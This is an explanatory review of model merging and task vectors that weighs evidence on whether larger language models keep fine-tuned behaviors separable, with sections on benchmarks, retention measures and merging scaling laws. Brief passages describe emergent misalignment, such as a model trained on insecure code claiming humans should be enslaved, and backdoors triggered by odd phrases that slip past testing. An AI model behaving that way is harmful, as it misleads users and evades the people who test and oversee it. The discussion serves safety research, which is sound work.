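# Model merging, task vectors and whether larger language models keep fine-tuned behaviors separate

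## Task vectors, merging and what compartmentalized storage would mean

Model merging combines several fine-tuned copies of a neural network into one network by arithmetic on their weights, without further training. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Developers typically start from one shared base model and train separate copies of it, called experts, on subjects such as mathematics, programming or medical questions. The merged model is the same size as the base model and often keeps much of what each expert learned. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes merging as a mainstream component of language model development.

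Merging experts can also cause interference, in which adding one expert's changes distorts or erases another expert's behavior. Interference seems to be lower in larger models. Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, merged experts of 1 billion to 64 billion parameters (weights) and concluded that larger models are easier to merge. One possible explanation is that a larger network has room to store each thing it learns separately. If so, a harmful behavior picked up in training might also be stored separately and could be removed without affecting other behaviors, which would matter for safety as well as convenience.

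### Fine-tuning and the task vector

Fine-tuning continues training a model on a smaller, narrower set of examples. At each step, the training algorithm computes how the error on a few examples would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the error. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change.

Write θ₀ for the complete list of the base model's weights and θ₁ for the expert's. The task vector is the difference between them, entry by entry:

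τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀

Adding τ₁ to the base model gives back the expert exactly. The entries of τ₁ tend to be tiny. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that ordinary supervised fine-tuning usually changes a weight by no more than 0.002.

Full fine-tuning takes a lot of computation and produces a task vector as large as the model itself. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which needs less computation and storage. It freezes the base weights and learns only a restricted change to some of the network's weight matrices. For a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the change is a product BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. With d and k both 4,096 and r equal to 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The pair of small matrices is a LoRA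 adapter, and the product BA (times a fixed scaling constant) is its task vector for that matrix.

An adapter is stored in its own file, and an engineer can swap it out in seconds by subtracting BA from the combined weights and adding a different adapter. But the adapter is separate only in storage, not in computation. Once it is active, the layer computes W₀x + BAx for every input x, even when x is unrelated to the adapter's training data.

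Merging depends on the shared base model. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, leaves its behavior unchanged, so two networks trained from scratch can do the same job with their units in different orders. Averaging them mixes unrelated units. Fine-tuned copies of one base model mostly keep its ordering, and their weights stay close together. Song and Zheng show that the average of two models has a loss at most (L/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² above the mean of their two losses, where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. This limit on the extra loss is small when the task vectors are small, because the two models are then close together.

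### Four merging rules

Suppose there are n experts with task vectors τ₁ to τₙ. Averaging takes the mean of the experts' weights, which amounts to adding the mean task vector to the base:

merged = (θ₁ + … + θₙ)/n = θ₀ + (τ₁ + … + τₙ)/n

Task arithmetic adds the task vectors up and multiplies the sum by a number λ, which the developer usually picks by trying several values on held-out data:

merged = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ)

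With λ = 1/n this is averaging again.

The TIES rule comes from Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, who traced interference to two sources. An entry that matters to one expert gets diluted by entries from other experts that moved a little and do nothing useful, and two experts may push the same weight in opposite directions. TIES therefore works in three steps. It trims each task vector, keeping the largest entries (by default the top 20%) and setting the rest to zero. For each weight it then elects a sign, the sign of the sum of the trimmed entries. Last, it averages only the nonzero entries that have the elected sign. If S is the set of experts whose trimmed entry agrees with the elected sign, the new value of that weight is

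merged weight = base weight + λ · (mean of the trimmed entries in S)

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", is the rule that Yu and colleagues introduced. It sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p:

new τ = (1 − m) ⊙ τ / (1 − p)

Here m is a random list of zeros and ones, with ones at the entries to drop, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The division keeps the expected change the same. For example, with p = 0.5, an entry of 6 becomes either 0 or 12, which still averages 6. Most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums over many entries, so the errors partly cancel. DARE only prepares the vectors, so it needs task arithmetic or TIES to combine them.

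A small example with a three-weight model and two experts, A and B, shows how the rules differ. All changes are in units of 0.0001.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A | 6 | −3 | −1 |
| Task vector B | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Averaging | 3.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| TIES, two largest entries kept, λ = 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Averaging keeps little more than half of A's main change, the 6 on the first weight, and the two experts nearly cancel on the second weight. Task arithmetic adds the vectors to get (7, 2, 3), then multiplies the result by λ to shrink it. TIES first trims A to (6, −3, 0) and B to (0, 5, 4). The trimmed sums are 6, 2 and 4, so it chooses a plus sign for all three weights. Only B's entry is positive on the second weight, so TIES uses B's value of 5 there.

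TIES kept every large change at full strength except one. Expert A requires the second weight to go down by 3, but the merge raised it by 5. No rule can make both changes when two experts require opposite changes to the same weight, though a model with more spare weights might have this conflict less often.

DARE offers an early hint that larger models have more spare room, which they would need to store fine-tuned behaviors separately. Yu and colleagues could randomly drop 90% of the entries in many models' task vectors with little harm, and the share rose with model size, up to 99% at 70 billion parameters. But this result fits poorly with the idea that each behavior occupies a few weights reserved for it. If a random 1% of the entries is enough to preserve a behavior, that behavior must be spread thinly over many weights.

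### Adding and subtracting skills

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced task arithmetic in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image classification tasks ranging from handwritten digits to satellite photographs, then added the task vectors together. To compare tasks of different difficulty, they divided the merged model's score on each task by the score of the model fine-tuned on that task alone. This measure, called normalized performance, is now common. Models made from two task vectors averaged 98.9%, and the best model made from all eight reached 91.2%.

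More surprisingly, subtracting a task vector can reduce the behavior that fine-tuning taught. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, on online comments rated highly toxic, which raised the share of toxic text in its output from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the base model lowered that model's share from 4.8% to 0.8%. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither number. Training the model directly to get worse at predicting toxic comments removed the toxic text entirely but wrecked the model, raising its perplexity above ten billion.

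Subtraction had a larger effect in larger models. The share of toxic outputs fell from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small, about a third, from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium, well over half, and by five sixths in GPT-2 Large. The CLIP models showed the same pattern. After subtraction, average accuracy on the unwanted tasks was 24.0% in the smallest of three models and 19.0% in the largest, even though the largest had started out better at them. Accuracy on a control task dropped by less than three points in each model.

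These results are real, but they support only a modest conclusion. Each toxicity figure comes from a thousand samples, so 0.8% is eight toxic texts. For each model, the experimenters used the largest subtraction that kept perplexity within half a point of the original. This is a fair way to compare model sizes, but the damage to general ability was small partly because this rule limited it. Perplexity on encyclopedia articles is also a coarse check. A model could become evasive about politics or worse at fiction without its perplexity changing much.

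The 4.8% reflected a tendency that the base model had acquired in its original training. The experimenters countered it by training a second, stronger version of the tendency and subtracting that, not by finding where the first version was stored and deleting it. So it is unclear what the subtraction removed.

### What "separable" can mean

People who say that a network keeps its fine-tuned behaviors separate may be making any of three claims, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

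**The task vectors point in different directions.** This claim is only about the weights. It is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two task vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles). Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors from different tasks were close to orthogonal and guessed that this was why adding them worked.

Vectors in a space with billions of dimensions can easily be nearly orthogonal. *Mostly Reading* (2026) points out that even two LoRA adapters driven by identical training signals come out nearly orthogonal if they start from different random values of A. Applying DARE twice to the same task vector, with p = 0.99 and fresh random choices each time, gives two vectors that share about one in a hundred of their surviving entries and have a cosine of about 0.01. In a 70-billion-parameter model, both would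 still do much the same job.

**Their effects on the outputs do not interact.** If expert A changes an answer in one way and expert B changes it in another, the merged model should show the sum of the two changes. Orthogonal task vectors do not guarantee this. For example, a toy network might multiply its input by two weights in turn, both equal to 1. Expert A raises the first weight to 2, and expert B raises the second to 2. The task vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal. For an input of 1, each expert alone raises the output from 1 to 2. Together they raise it to 4, whereas adding the two effects would give 3. Layers in a real network feed into one another in a similar way, and Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) warn in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* that the geometry of the weights need not match the geometry of behavior.

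Forcing adapters to be orthogonal does not seem to help much, at least in image generators. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, used random masks to merge pairs of adapters so that their contributions inside each layer were strictly orthogonal. When human judges chose which image better represented both concepts, they split almost evenly between these merges and merges whose random masks did not enforce orthogonality. Some theory supports the opposite view. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that one underlying property can produce both orthogonal weights and clean separation of tasks. But if orthogonality also arises for more mundane reasons, observing it is only weak evidence of that property.

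**In compartmentalized storage, each behavior is confined to its own inputs and can be removed alone.** A task vector learned from medical questions would leave answers about cooking unchanged, and removing the medical behavior would not affect anything else the model does. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) formalizes the confinement requirement as weight disentanglement and proposes it as the condition that makes task arithmetic work. This condition is stricter than requiring effects to be additive. If one expert makes every answer ruder and another makes every answer longer, their effects might add perfectly even though neither is confined to particular inputs.

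If a developer built a model as θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂ and still has τ₂, subtracting it gives exactly θ₀ + τ₁, however entangled the two behaviors are inside the network. Removing a behavior this way therefore doesn't show that the model stored it separately. Removal is harder when a model learned good and bad behavior in the same training run, because nobody has a separate vector for the bad behavior.

Only the third claim amounts to containment, which means keeping a learned misbehavior from affecting other situations, or being able to remove it without harming the rest of the model. Most measurements of merged models are of angles, benchmark scores or the sum of effects, so it matters a lot how much we can infer from them about whether a misbehavior is confined or removable.

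Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior on unrelated questions that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also made alarming statements unrelated to programming, such as that humans should be enslaved. One task vector can thus carry both the behavior its examples taught and a broader one. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, found that the two can weaken at different rates in a merge.

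A backdoor is a trained behavior meant to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model acts normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor. Even when a backdoor is confined to its trigger inputs as intended, it can still be very hard to remove.

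## Benchmark tests of merged models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters

The idea that larger models store fine-tuned behaviors more separately comes mostly from benchmark scores. Researchers merge experts at several model sizes, test each merged model on its experts' tasks, and usually find that the larger models lose less performance. The smaller losses could mean that the experts interfere less with each other, or that the larger base model was already good at the tasks, so fine-tuning added little that merging could remove. Most published scores don't show which explanation is correct.

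### PaLM-2 at four sizes

Yadav and colleagues used PaLM-2, a family of language models from Google, at 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion parameters. At each size they started from two base models, the pretrained model and an instruction-tuned version that had been further trained on many tasks phrased as instructions. They fine-tuned each base model separately on eight categories of task, such as sentiment analysis and paraphrase identification, which produced 64 experts. They then merged groups of two, four, six or eight experts by averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE followed by TIES. They used three random seeds for each combination, which produced 384 merged models.

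On the experts' tasks, normalized performance (where 1 means that merging caused no loss) rose with model size, and more experts could be merged successfully in larger models. At 64 billion parameters, the merging methods gave very similar results. Plain averaging did about as well as TIES, even though TIES is designed to resolve conflicts between experts.

Perhaps few conflicts remained to resolve. But averaging eight experts also shrinks each task vector to an eighth of its length. If the merged model still scores close to its experts, either it needed only a small part of each change or the changes from the other seven experts happened to help too, and neither explanation requires the model to store the fine-tuned behaviors separately.

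At 8 billion parameters, going from two merged experts to eight cut normalized performance from 0.66 to 0.39 on the plain base model, but only from 0.91 to 0.86 on the instruction-tuned one. Both bases have the same number of weights, so spare capacity can't explain the difference. The base model's quality therefore matters independently of its size, and because larger models are usually better, comparisons across sizes partly measure quality.

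Yadav and colleagues also tested the merged models on held-out tasks, which none of the experts had trained on. Merging consistently improved these scores, and merges of eight large experts often did better than a single model trained on all the tasks together. The improvement counts against compartmentalized storage, because if each task vector affected only its own task's inputs, merging would not change performance on held-out tasks. Some of the gain may come from a general habit, such as answering in the expected format, but such a habit would still be affecting tasks other than the ones it was learned on.

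The 2024 abstract of "What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?" states that larger models "facilitate easier merging." The 2025 journal abstract states instead that they "perform better when merged," without explaining the change. The newer wording is safer because a merged 64-billion-parameter model may do better than a merged 1-billion-parameter model by being better at nearly everything. "Easier merging" suggests that the larger model's experts interfere less with each other.

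### The trouble with dividing by the expert's score

Normalized performance is supposed to correct for differences in ability between models, but it leaves out the base model. Write b for the base model's score on a task, e for the expert's and m for the merged model's. Then

normalized performance = m / e

retention = (m − b) / (e − b)

Retention is 0 if the merged model has lost everything that fine-tuning added to the score and 1 if it has kept all of it. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders, as these invented numbers show:

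| Invented example | Base | Expert | Merged | Normalized performance | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 30 | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Large model | 85 | 90 | 87 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

The large model merged far better by normalized performance, yet merging removed 60% of what fine-tuning had added to its score, compared with only 40% for the small model. Normalized performance favored the large model because fine-tuning had added less to its score. Even if merging had removed that entire gain, the score would have fallen only from 90 to 85, a normalized performance of 0.94.

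A little algebra shows where the extra credit comes from. With R for retention,

normalized performance = R + (1 − R) · b/e

The second term is the part of normalized performance that comes from what the base model could already do. As b approaches e, normalized performance approaches 1 for any value of R.

This could change how we read the PaLM-2 results at 8 billion parameters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the plain base model scored 10% as high as its experts and the instruction-tuned base scored 80% as high. Going from two experts to eight would then have lowered retention by similar amounts, from 0.62 to 0.32 on the plain base and from 0.55 to 0.30 on the instruction-tuned one. The difference between 0.39 and 0.86 would come almost entirely from the base models' own scores. The real base scores may have been quite different, but the normalized figures alone don't rule this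 out.

In *CABS+*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) merged six GPT-2 experts on language-understanding tasks. One of the tasks, RTE, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, so guessing gets about half the answers right. The expert scored 65.3%, and the model merged by task arithmetic scored 46.2%. The merged model did no better than guessing, although its normalized performance of 0.71 could be read as partial success.

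Retention is unreliable when fine-tuning adds little, because the denominator is then small. In the invented large-model example, the expert gained only five points over the base. On a test of 1,000 questions, sampling error alone moves each score by about a point, so the retention of 0.40 could easily have come out as 0.1 or 0.7. Retention is meaningless if an expert scores below its base. It also doesn't distinguish an expert's own surviving changes from gains due to another expert. It is still the better measure of how much of a fine-tuned behavior survived, provided that fine-tuning made a clear difference.

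### Open models from 2 to 9 billion parameters

PaLM-2's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat those experiments. In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison using open models, Google's Gemma-2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters and Meta's Llama-3 at 3 and 8 billion. They took a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version of each and fine-tuned all eight separately on instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety, which produced 40 experts. For each base model, they merged its five experts using nine methods, counting two variants of one method separately.

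They also tested the merged models on other abilities, including general knowledge, reading comprehension and translation from French. They divided these scores by the base model's, so a figure below 1 means that the merged model got worse at things its experts hadn't trained on. Averaged over the nine rules, the results were:

| Base models | Experts' tasks, smaller model | Experts' tasks, larger model | Other abilities, smaller model | Other abilities, larger model |
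|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, pretrained (2B and 9B) | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2, instruction-tuned (2B and 9B) | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3, pretrained (3B and 8B) | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3, instruction-tuned (3B and 8B) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

For the pretrained models, size made a large difference on the experts' tasks. He et al. suggest that small models have limited capacity, so tasks compete for the same weights. But instruction tuning made about as much difference without adding capacity. It raised the score of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma from 0.71 to 0.89 and that of the 3-billion-parameter Llama from 0.69 to 0.95. By this measure, the small instruction-tuned Llama merged better than the pretrained Llama with more than twice as many weights.

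The size effect reversed among the instruction-tuned Llamas, where the 3-billion-parameter model had the higher normalized performance under all nine rules. He and colleagues write that all merging methods did better on larger models in both families, but their full results don't show this.

One proposed explanation for why instruction tuning helps so much is that experts trained from an instruction-tuned model share a longer stretch of training, so their weights end up closer together. That may be part of it, but a simpler possibility is that when merging weakens the experts' changes, the merged model falls back on a base that can already follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma experts averaged about 61% on their own tasks whether they started from the plain or the instruction-tuned base (calculated by dividing the merged models' raw scores by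 their normalized ones). Yet under task arithmetic, the merged model scored 55.6% from the plain base and 64.4% from the instruction-tuned one.

Base scores would help decide between these explanations, but He and colleagues show them only as dashed lines in a chart that averages Gemma and Llama. Readers can therefore estimate retention roughly but can't calculate it for each model.

Their large experts also differed from the small ones in how they were trained. They trained the large ones with a learning rate five times higher, so each training step changed the weights more. The large mathematics experts also received an extra round of reinforcement learning, in which the model practices on problems and is rewarded for good answers. *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?* reports that merging success rises and then falls as training gets noisier, and the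 learning rate is one of the settings that control this noise. The higher rate could therefore have made the large experts either easier or harder to merge.

The two right-hand columns of the table matter most for containment. The larger merged model lost more of its other abilities in all four pairs, and in 33 of the 36 comparisons between a small and a large model merged under the same rule. The plain 9-billion-parameter Gemma kept 90% of its experts' performance on their tasks but only 75% of the base model's performance on other tasks, where the smaller plain Gemma kept 97%. We would expect the opposite if extra capacity let a model confine each fine-tuned behavior to its own inputs.

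The higher learning rate may well explain much of this damage, so it would be wrong to conclude that larger models are inherently worse at preserving unrelated abilities. The result shows that a merged model can score well on its experts' tasks despite large changes in its performance on other tasks, which a study that tests only the experts' tasks would miss.

Localize-and-Stitch, one of the merging methods, keeps only the entries of each task vector that matter most for its task. Its developers had recommended keeping 5% to 10% of them. In tests by He and colleagues, larger models needed more than 10%, and the team suggested that larger models spread knowledge more broadly over their weights. Like the earlier DARE result, this is evidence against the idea that larger models store each skill in a small block of weights, though each behavior could still have its own direction spread over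 many weights.

The choice of merging rule still made a large difference at these sizes. On the base 8-billion-parameter Llama, merging the same five experts gave 5.2% accuracy at instruction following with Fisher merging, which weights each entry by an estimate of its importance, and 37.3% with Localize-and-Stitch. A skill that nearly vanishes under one rule may therefore be recoverable from the same experts with another, so its loss reflects the rule as well as how the base model stores things.

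### A merged model that beats its experts

Liu and colleagues extended the size comparison to 70 billion parameters. They measured what they call the relative synergy score:

relative synergy = (merged score − experts' score) / experts' score

Both scores are averages over the tasks, and the experts' average uses each expert's score on its own task. The result is normalized performance minus 1, written as a percentage. The comparison mainly used plain task arithmetic, to keep sophisticated merging algorithms from influencing the results.

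| Model size | Experts' average | Merged average | Relative synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 85.10% | 84.20% | −1.06% |
| 13 billion | 87.50% | 87.45% | −0.06% |
| 70 billion | 90.20% | 91.35% | +1.28% |

They give two reasons for the trend. Larger models can store knowledge about each task in "potentially near-orthogonal parameter subspaces," and they have redundant weights that can make up for damaged ones. The first reason is close to the compartmentalized storage hypothesis, but it is a conjecture to explain three scores. The main text reports no measurement of such subspaces at any of the three model sizes. They did measure the overlap between task vectors, but they varied the training settings, not the size of the model.

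Other explanations fit those scores equally well. The experts' average rose from 85% to 90% with model size, and the base models presumably improved too. Liu and colleagues don't give the base scores for this test, so nobody can calculate retention from it. The effect is also only about two points between the smallest and largest models, with no reported margin of error.

The positive score at 70 billion parameters is a problem for the separate-storage explanation. If each expert's behavior were intact in the merged model and had no effect on the others' inputs, the merged model would match its experts exactly, with a relative synergy of zero. A score above zero suggests that changes learned for one task improved performance on another, which means the tasks interacted. Merging might also have reduced overfitting in the individual experts. Taken literally, the scores fit separate storage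 best at 13 billion parameters, where relative synergy is −0.06%.

The choice of tasks affected the results much more than model size did. Merging experts on two similar paraphrase datasets gave a relative synergy of +0.73%, compared with −0.30% for sentiment and textual entailment and −14.06% for instruction following and grade-school mathematics, where the average score fell from 60.4% to 51.9%. The gap between the best and worst pairs is about six times the gap between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models.

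Experts trained on similar tasks could still merge badly when their texts came from different fields. Merging two sentiment experts, one trained on film reviews and the other on business reviews, gave +0.38%. The result was −7.32% when the second expert was trained on financial news instead.

Liu and colleagues attribute these losses to dissimilar tasks changing distinct regions of the parameter space, which they say makes destructive interference more likely. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation of the effect of model size, in which distinct subspaces make interference less likely. Both explanations could be true if the regions and the subspaces are different kinds of thing, but the researchers would need measurements to show that.

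The task pairs differ in difficulty as well as similarity. Instruction following and mathematics were much harder tests, with experts averaging 60% rather than nearly 90%, so there was more room for the score to fall. The −14.06% change shows that merging can seriously reduce performance, but it doesn't establish that dissimilarity was the cause.

### Merging publicly available checkpoints

In most merging experiments, researchers fine-tune their own models on clearly separate tasks. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, instead collected fine-tuned models that other people had published. They found twelve for each of four base models: Llama-3 at 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3 at 4 and 8 billion. The collection included an Italian-language model, several for finance, and several whose makers had tried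 to stop them from refusing requests.

The experiments tested merges of two to ten randomly chosen checkpoints, and of all twelve, on sixteen general benchmarks. They measured overall improvement on the base model rather than whether each checkpoint's specialty survived. Only a quarter of the individual checkpoints beat their own base model, and the average checkpoint scored 1.1 points below it.

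Task arithmetic, which in this setup amounted to averaging, still produced improvements. With two checkpoints, about half of the merged models beat the base. With six or more, all of them did. The gains were small, however, and the more elaborate rules did worse. With all twelve checkpoints, the changes from the base model's average accuracy were as follows, in percentage points:

| Merging rule | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
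|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | +0.89 | +1.56 | +0.88 | +0.74 |
| TIES | +0.27 | +0.08 | +0.24 | −0.08 |
| TSV-Merge | −0.33 | −3.79 | −2.04 | −3.28 |
| Iso-C | −2.48 | −8.84 | −6.95 | −3.16 |

Larger models had no consistent advantage here. Within each family, the larger of the two models did better in only two of eight comparisons. Each entry comes from a single merged model and the range of sizes is narrow, so this is weak evidence about what happens at 64 or 70 billion parameters. It does show that doubling a model's size doesn't reliably prevent a bad merge.

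TSV-Merge and Iso-C both failed, although they are designed to control the directions of the experts' changes. TSV-Merge keeps the strongest directions in each task vector and makes them orthogonal to those of the other experts before adding them. Iso-C adds the task vectors first and then gives every direction in the sum equal strength. Hitit and colleagues found that both methods moved the merged model much farther from its base than task arithmetic did, and that models farther from the base tended to perform worse. Making the directions orthogonal did not keep the behaviors from damaging the model, and it also brought no clear benefit in the image generators that Zhang and colleagues tested.

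Merging worked much better in a separate experiment with mathematics and medical experts. A model merged from both groups did nearly as well on each subject as one merged from that subject's experts alone. Hitit and colleagues conclude that clearly separated roles make merging easier and that the problems in their main experiment came from overlapping and conflicting checkpoints.

This result seems to contradict the CABS+ finding that dissimilar tasks merge badly, since mathematics and medicine are hardly similar. Both results can hold if success depends on the particular combination. *Demystifying Mergeability* supports this view by reporting that how well a model merges depends on the merging method and the partner tasks, and that the properties that predict success vary between architectures and methods. A claim that larger models merge better is therefore incomplete unless it specifies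 the tasks and the merging method.

Hitit and colleagues report average scores from which retention can be calculated. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the base scored 56.9%, the checkpoint they list as the best scored 59.0%, and the merge of all twelve checkpoints by task arithmetic scored about 58.4%. The merge's retention is about 0.74, so it lost roughly a quarter of the best checkpoint's advantage over the base, although its normalized performance of 0.99 suggests almost no loss.

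Even this calculation is only a rough guide, because the checkpoint listed as the best in each of the four sets wasn't actually the best. Some individual checkpoints in every set scored higher, including 75% of those made from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen. This also undermines the conclusion that merged models often beat every checkpoint that went into them, though not the comparison with the base models. The calculation doesn't work for the other three bases, because the listed checkpoint scored only 0.1 points above its base in one case and below it in the other two. The sixteen benchmarks are also general tests, so a merged model could lose all the Italian that one checkpoint had learned without its average score changing much.

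The PaLM-2 ratios and the CABS+ size scores show some of the clearest trends with model size, but they can't show how much of the fine-tuning survived merging without the base models' scores on the same tasks. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Gu and colleagues, measures the loss of merged models directly instead of dividing benchmark scores.

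## How the loss of merged models falls with size

Cross-entropy loss measures how well a language model predicts text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next, and the model's overall loss is the average over many positions. Perfect prediction gives a loss of 0. For merges of nine experts, Wang and colleagues report an average loss of 0.739 at 0.5 billion parameters, which means that the merged model typically gave the right token a probability of about 48%. At 32 billion parameters, the average loss is 0.430, which corresponds to a probability of about 65%.

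The researchers made more than 10,000 merged models from the Qwen2.5 family, in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. At each size they trained nine experts: five on branches of mathematics and one each on biology, chemistry, physics and code. They then merged between one and nine of these experts by averaging, task arithmetic, TIES or DARE. They tried every group of experts for models up to 8 billion parameters and a sample of groups for larger models. For each number of experts, k, they averaged the loss over the groups they had tried.

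The averages fit a simple formula:

average loss = L* + B·N^(−β) + A₀·N^(−γ)/(k + b)

N is the model size in billions of parameters, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first two terms are the floor, the loss that the curve approaches as more experts are merged. L* is the part of the floor that would remain however large the model became. The last term is the tail, the extra loss from merging only a few experts. It roughly halves when the number of experts, k, doubles, and b is a small correction. The formula fits the data very closely, and measurements at one, two and four experts are enough to predict the rest of the curve. Merging six experts gives about 90% of the improvement.

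Adding experts lowers the loss here, whereas in the PaLM-2 experiments it lowered normalized performance. The results differ because the starting points differ. At k = 1, the average loss on algebra covers all nine experts, eight of which were trained on something else. As k grows, a group is more likely to include the algebra expert, though only at 1/k of its full strength. The tail is therefore largest at k = 1, where nothing has been merged, and the formula does not compare a merged model with the expert for the subject being tested.

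### Where the tail comes from

Wang and colleagues derive the 1/k shape from two facts about averages and curved surfaces. Write the merged model as

merged = θ₀ + (c/k)(v₁ + … + v_k)

where v₁ to v_k are the task vectors of the chosen experts. The constant c is 1 for averaging and 0.8 for the version of task arithmetic used here. Let μ be the mean of all the experts' task vectors and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how widely they spread around that mean in each direction. The merged update is then cμ + ε, where ε depends on which experts happened to be in the group.

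Averaging k independent draws divides their variance by k, so the covariance of ε is c²Σ/k. For small ε, a second-order expansion approximates the loss near θ₀ + cμ:

L ≈ L(θ₀ + cμ) + a·ε + ½ εᵀHε

Here a is the slope of the loss at that point and H is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. Averaged over many groups, ε is zero, so the slope term disappears. The curvature term stays because the loss bends upward on both sides of the mean. That leaves

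average loss ≈ L(θ₀ + cμ) + (c²/2)·Tr(HΣ)/k

The trace Tr(HΣ) measures how much the experts differ in directions where the loss is curved. It is zero if they differ only in directions where the loss is flat.

Suppose a model has one weight, and half the experts raise it by 1 and half by 3. The mean increase is 2 and the variance is 1. If the curvature is 0.1, the loss of a randomly chosen expert is on average 0.05 above the loss at the mean. Averaging the weights of two independently drawn experts cuts this gap to 0.025, and averaging ten cuts it to 0.005.

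The fitted values agree well with the theory. Task arithmetic used the same experts as averaging but with c = 0.8, so its tail should be 0.64 (0.8²) times as large. In biology the fitted A₀ was 0.104 for task arithmetic and 0.159 for averaging, a ratio of 0.66. The ratios for chemistry and physics were 0.65 and 0.66.

The derivation assumes a fixed model size, so it doesn't explain why the floor or the tail would change as models grow. The powers of N in the formula come entirely from curve fitting. The derivation also doesn't cover every step of TIES and DARE, which alter the task vectors before combining them, although the same curve fits their results.

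The theory also treats the experts as draws from an unlimited supply, when there were only nine. Only one merge of all nine is possible, so the loss can't vary between groups of that size. In chemistry at 0.5 billion parameters, the variance of the loss between groups fell about 36-fold from one expert to eight, while a 1/k rule would predict an eightfold drop. Correcting the theory for the small pool keeps the 1/k shape but puts the fitted floor slightly below the loss of the nine-expert merge, so the floor is an extrapolation to more experts than were trained.

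### How much of the drop is floor and how much is tail

From 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average loss of a nine-expert merge fell by 42%. The fitted constants can be used to split this drop into floor and tail. Code is the most favorable domain for the idea that larger models merge more cleanly, because its tail shrinks the most. For averaging, its floor at 0.5 billion parameters is

0.283 + 0.209 × 0.5^(−0.412) = 0.560

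and its tail with nine experts is

0.0821 × 0.5^(−0.137) / (9 + 0.435) = 0.0096

Repeating this at 32 billion parameters, and for biology, gives:

| Nine experts, merged by averaging | 0.5 billion | 32 billion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, floor | 0.560 | 0.333 | 0.227 |
| Code, tail | 0.0096 | 0.0054 | 0.0042 |
| Biology, floor | 1.442 | 0.809 | 0.632 |
| Biology, tail | 0.0176 | 0.0176 | 0.0000 |

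The tail accounts for about 2% of the drop in loss for code and none of the drop for biology. The same calculation for all nine domains gives average losses of 0.736 and 0.430, very close to the measured values. The floor accounts for all but 0.0006 of the 0.307 drop in average loss.

Merging nine experts makes any tail small, so the change in the tail itself with model size is a fairer test. Over this 64-fold increase in size, the fitted A₀·N^(−γ) shrinks by 43% in code, 11% in analysis and less than 4% in each of the other seven domains. In five of those seven, the fitted γ is effectively zero. In a separate fit that allowed the tail to grow, it grew very slightly in algebra, biology and chemistry. Wang and colleagues accurately describe the tails as "flat-to-decreasing," though most are flat.

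The measured losses are slightly more favorable to averaging. Going from one expert to nine lowered the average loss by 0.077 at 0.5 billion parameters and by 0.063 at 32 billion, so the benefit of adding experts shrank by about a fifth. DARE shows no such trend, since going from one expert to eight lowered the loss by 0.035 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.057 at 32 billion and 0.039 at 72 billion.

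In a further test on Llama models, the larger model had a higher loss after merging. As the number of experts rose from one to nine, the average loss fell from 0.760 to 0.722 at 3 billion parameters and from 0.784 to 0.733 at 8 billion. The 8-billion-parameter merges also had the longer tail. But the two Llama models came from different releases and had different experts, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size itself.

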